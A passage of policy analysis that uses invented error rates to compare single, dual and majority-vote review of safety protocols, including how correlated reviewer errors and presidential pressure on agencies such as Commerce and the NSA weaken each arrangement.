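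Out of 100 protocols, of which 20 are unsafe, a single reviewer would wrongly approve 6 and wrongly refuse 24. Two reviewers would wrongly approve about 2 and wrongly refuse about 41. The second reviewer prevents roughly one bad approval for every four extra mistaken refusals. That trade-off is worth making if a bad approval could help someone start an epidemic, but not if the risk is modest, especially if each refusal delays a useful product by months.

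The gain shrinks if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. With an error rate of p for each and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the share of unsafe protocols that both approve is:

p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

This gives the 9% above when ρ is 0, 19.5% when ρ is 0.5, and 30% when ρ is 1, which is no better than one reviewer. Two bodies that relied on the same developer's test results, or hired people with the same training, could easily be closer to 19.5% than to 9%.

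A third reviewer could settle disagreements between the first two. With the same invented error rates, and assuming the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, the first two would disagree in 42% of cases. The table shows how often each arrangement would fail, both normally and when a president could dictate one reviewer's answer.

| Arrangement | Unsafe protocol approved | Sound protocol refused | Unsafe protocol approved when one reviewer must say yes | Sound protocol refused when one reviewer must say no |
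|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 9% | 51% | 30% | 100% |
| Three reviewers, two must approve | 21.6% | 21.6% | 51% | 51% |

Requiring two approvals works well against a president who wants to help a company, since the honest reviewer still stops 70% of the unsafe protocols. It does nothing against a president who wants to hurt a company, because a single refusal is enough to block a protocol. The majority rule gives some protection against both and makes fewer mistakes than a single reviewer, but it is slower and needs a third group of experts in a field that has trouble staffing even one group.

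None of these arrangements helps if the president can dictate every reviewer's answer. The president could pressure both the Commerce Department and the NSA, so their reviews would not be independent of each other. A federal office paired with a private verifier would be harder to control, if the office could not withdraw the verifier's licence during a review. A state body would be even harder to control, but its reviewers might not be allowed to see the classified evidence the federal office relied on.
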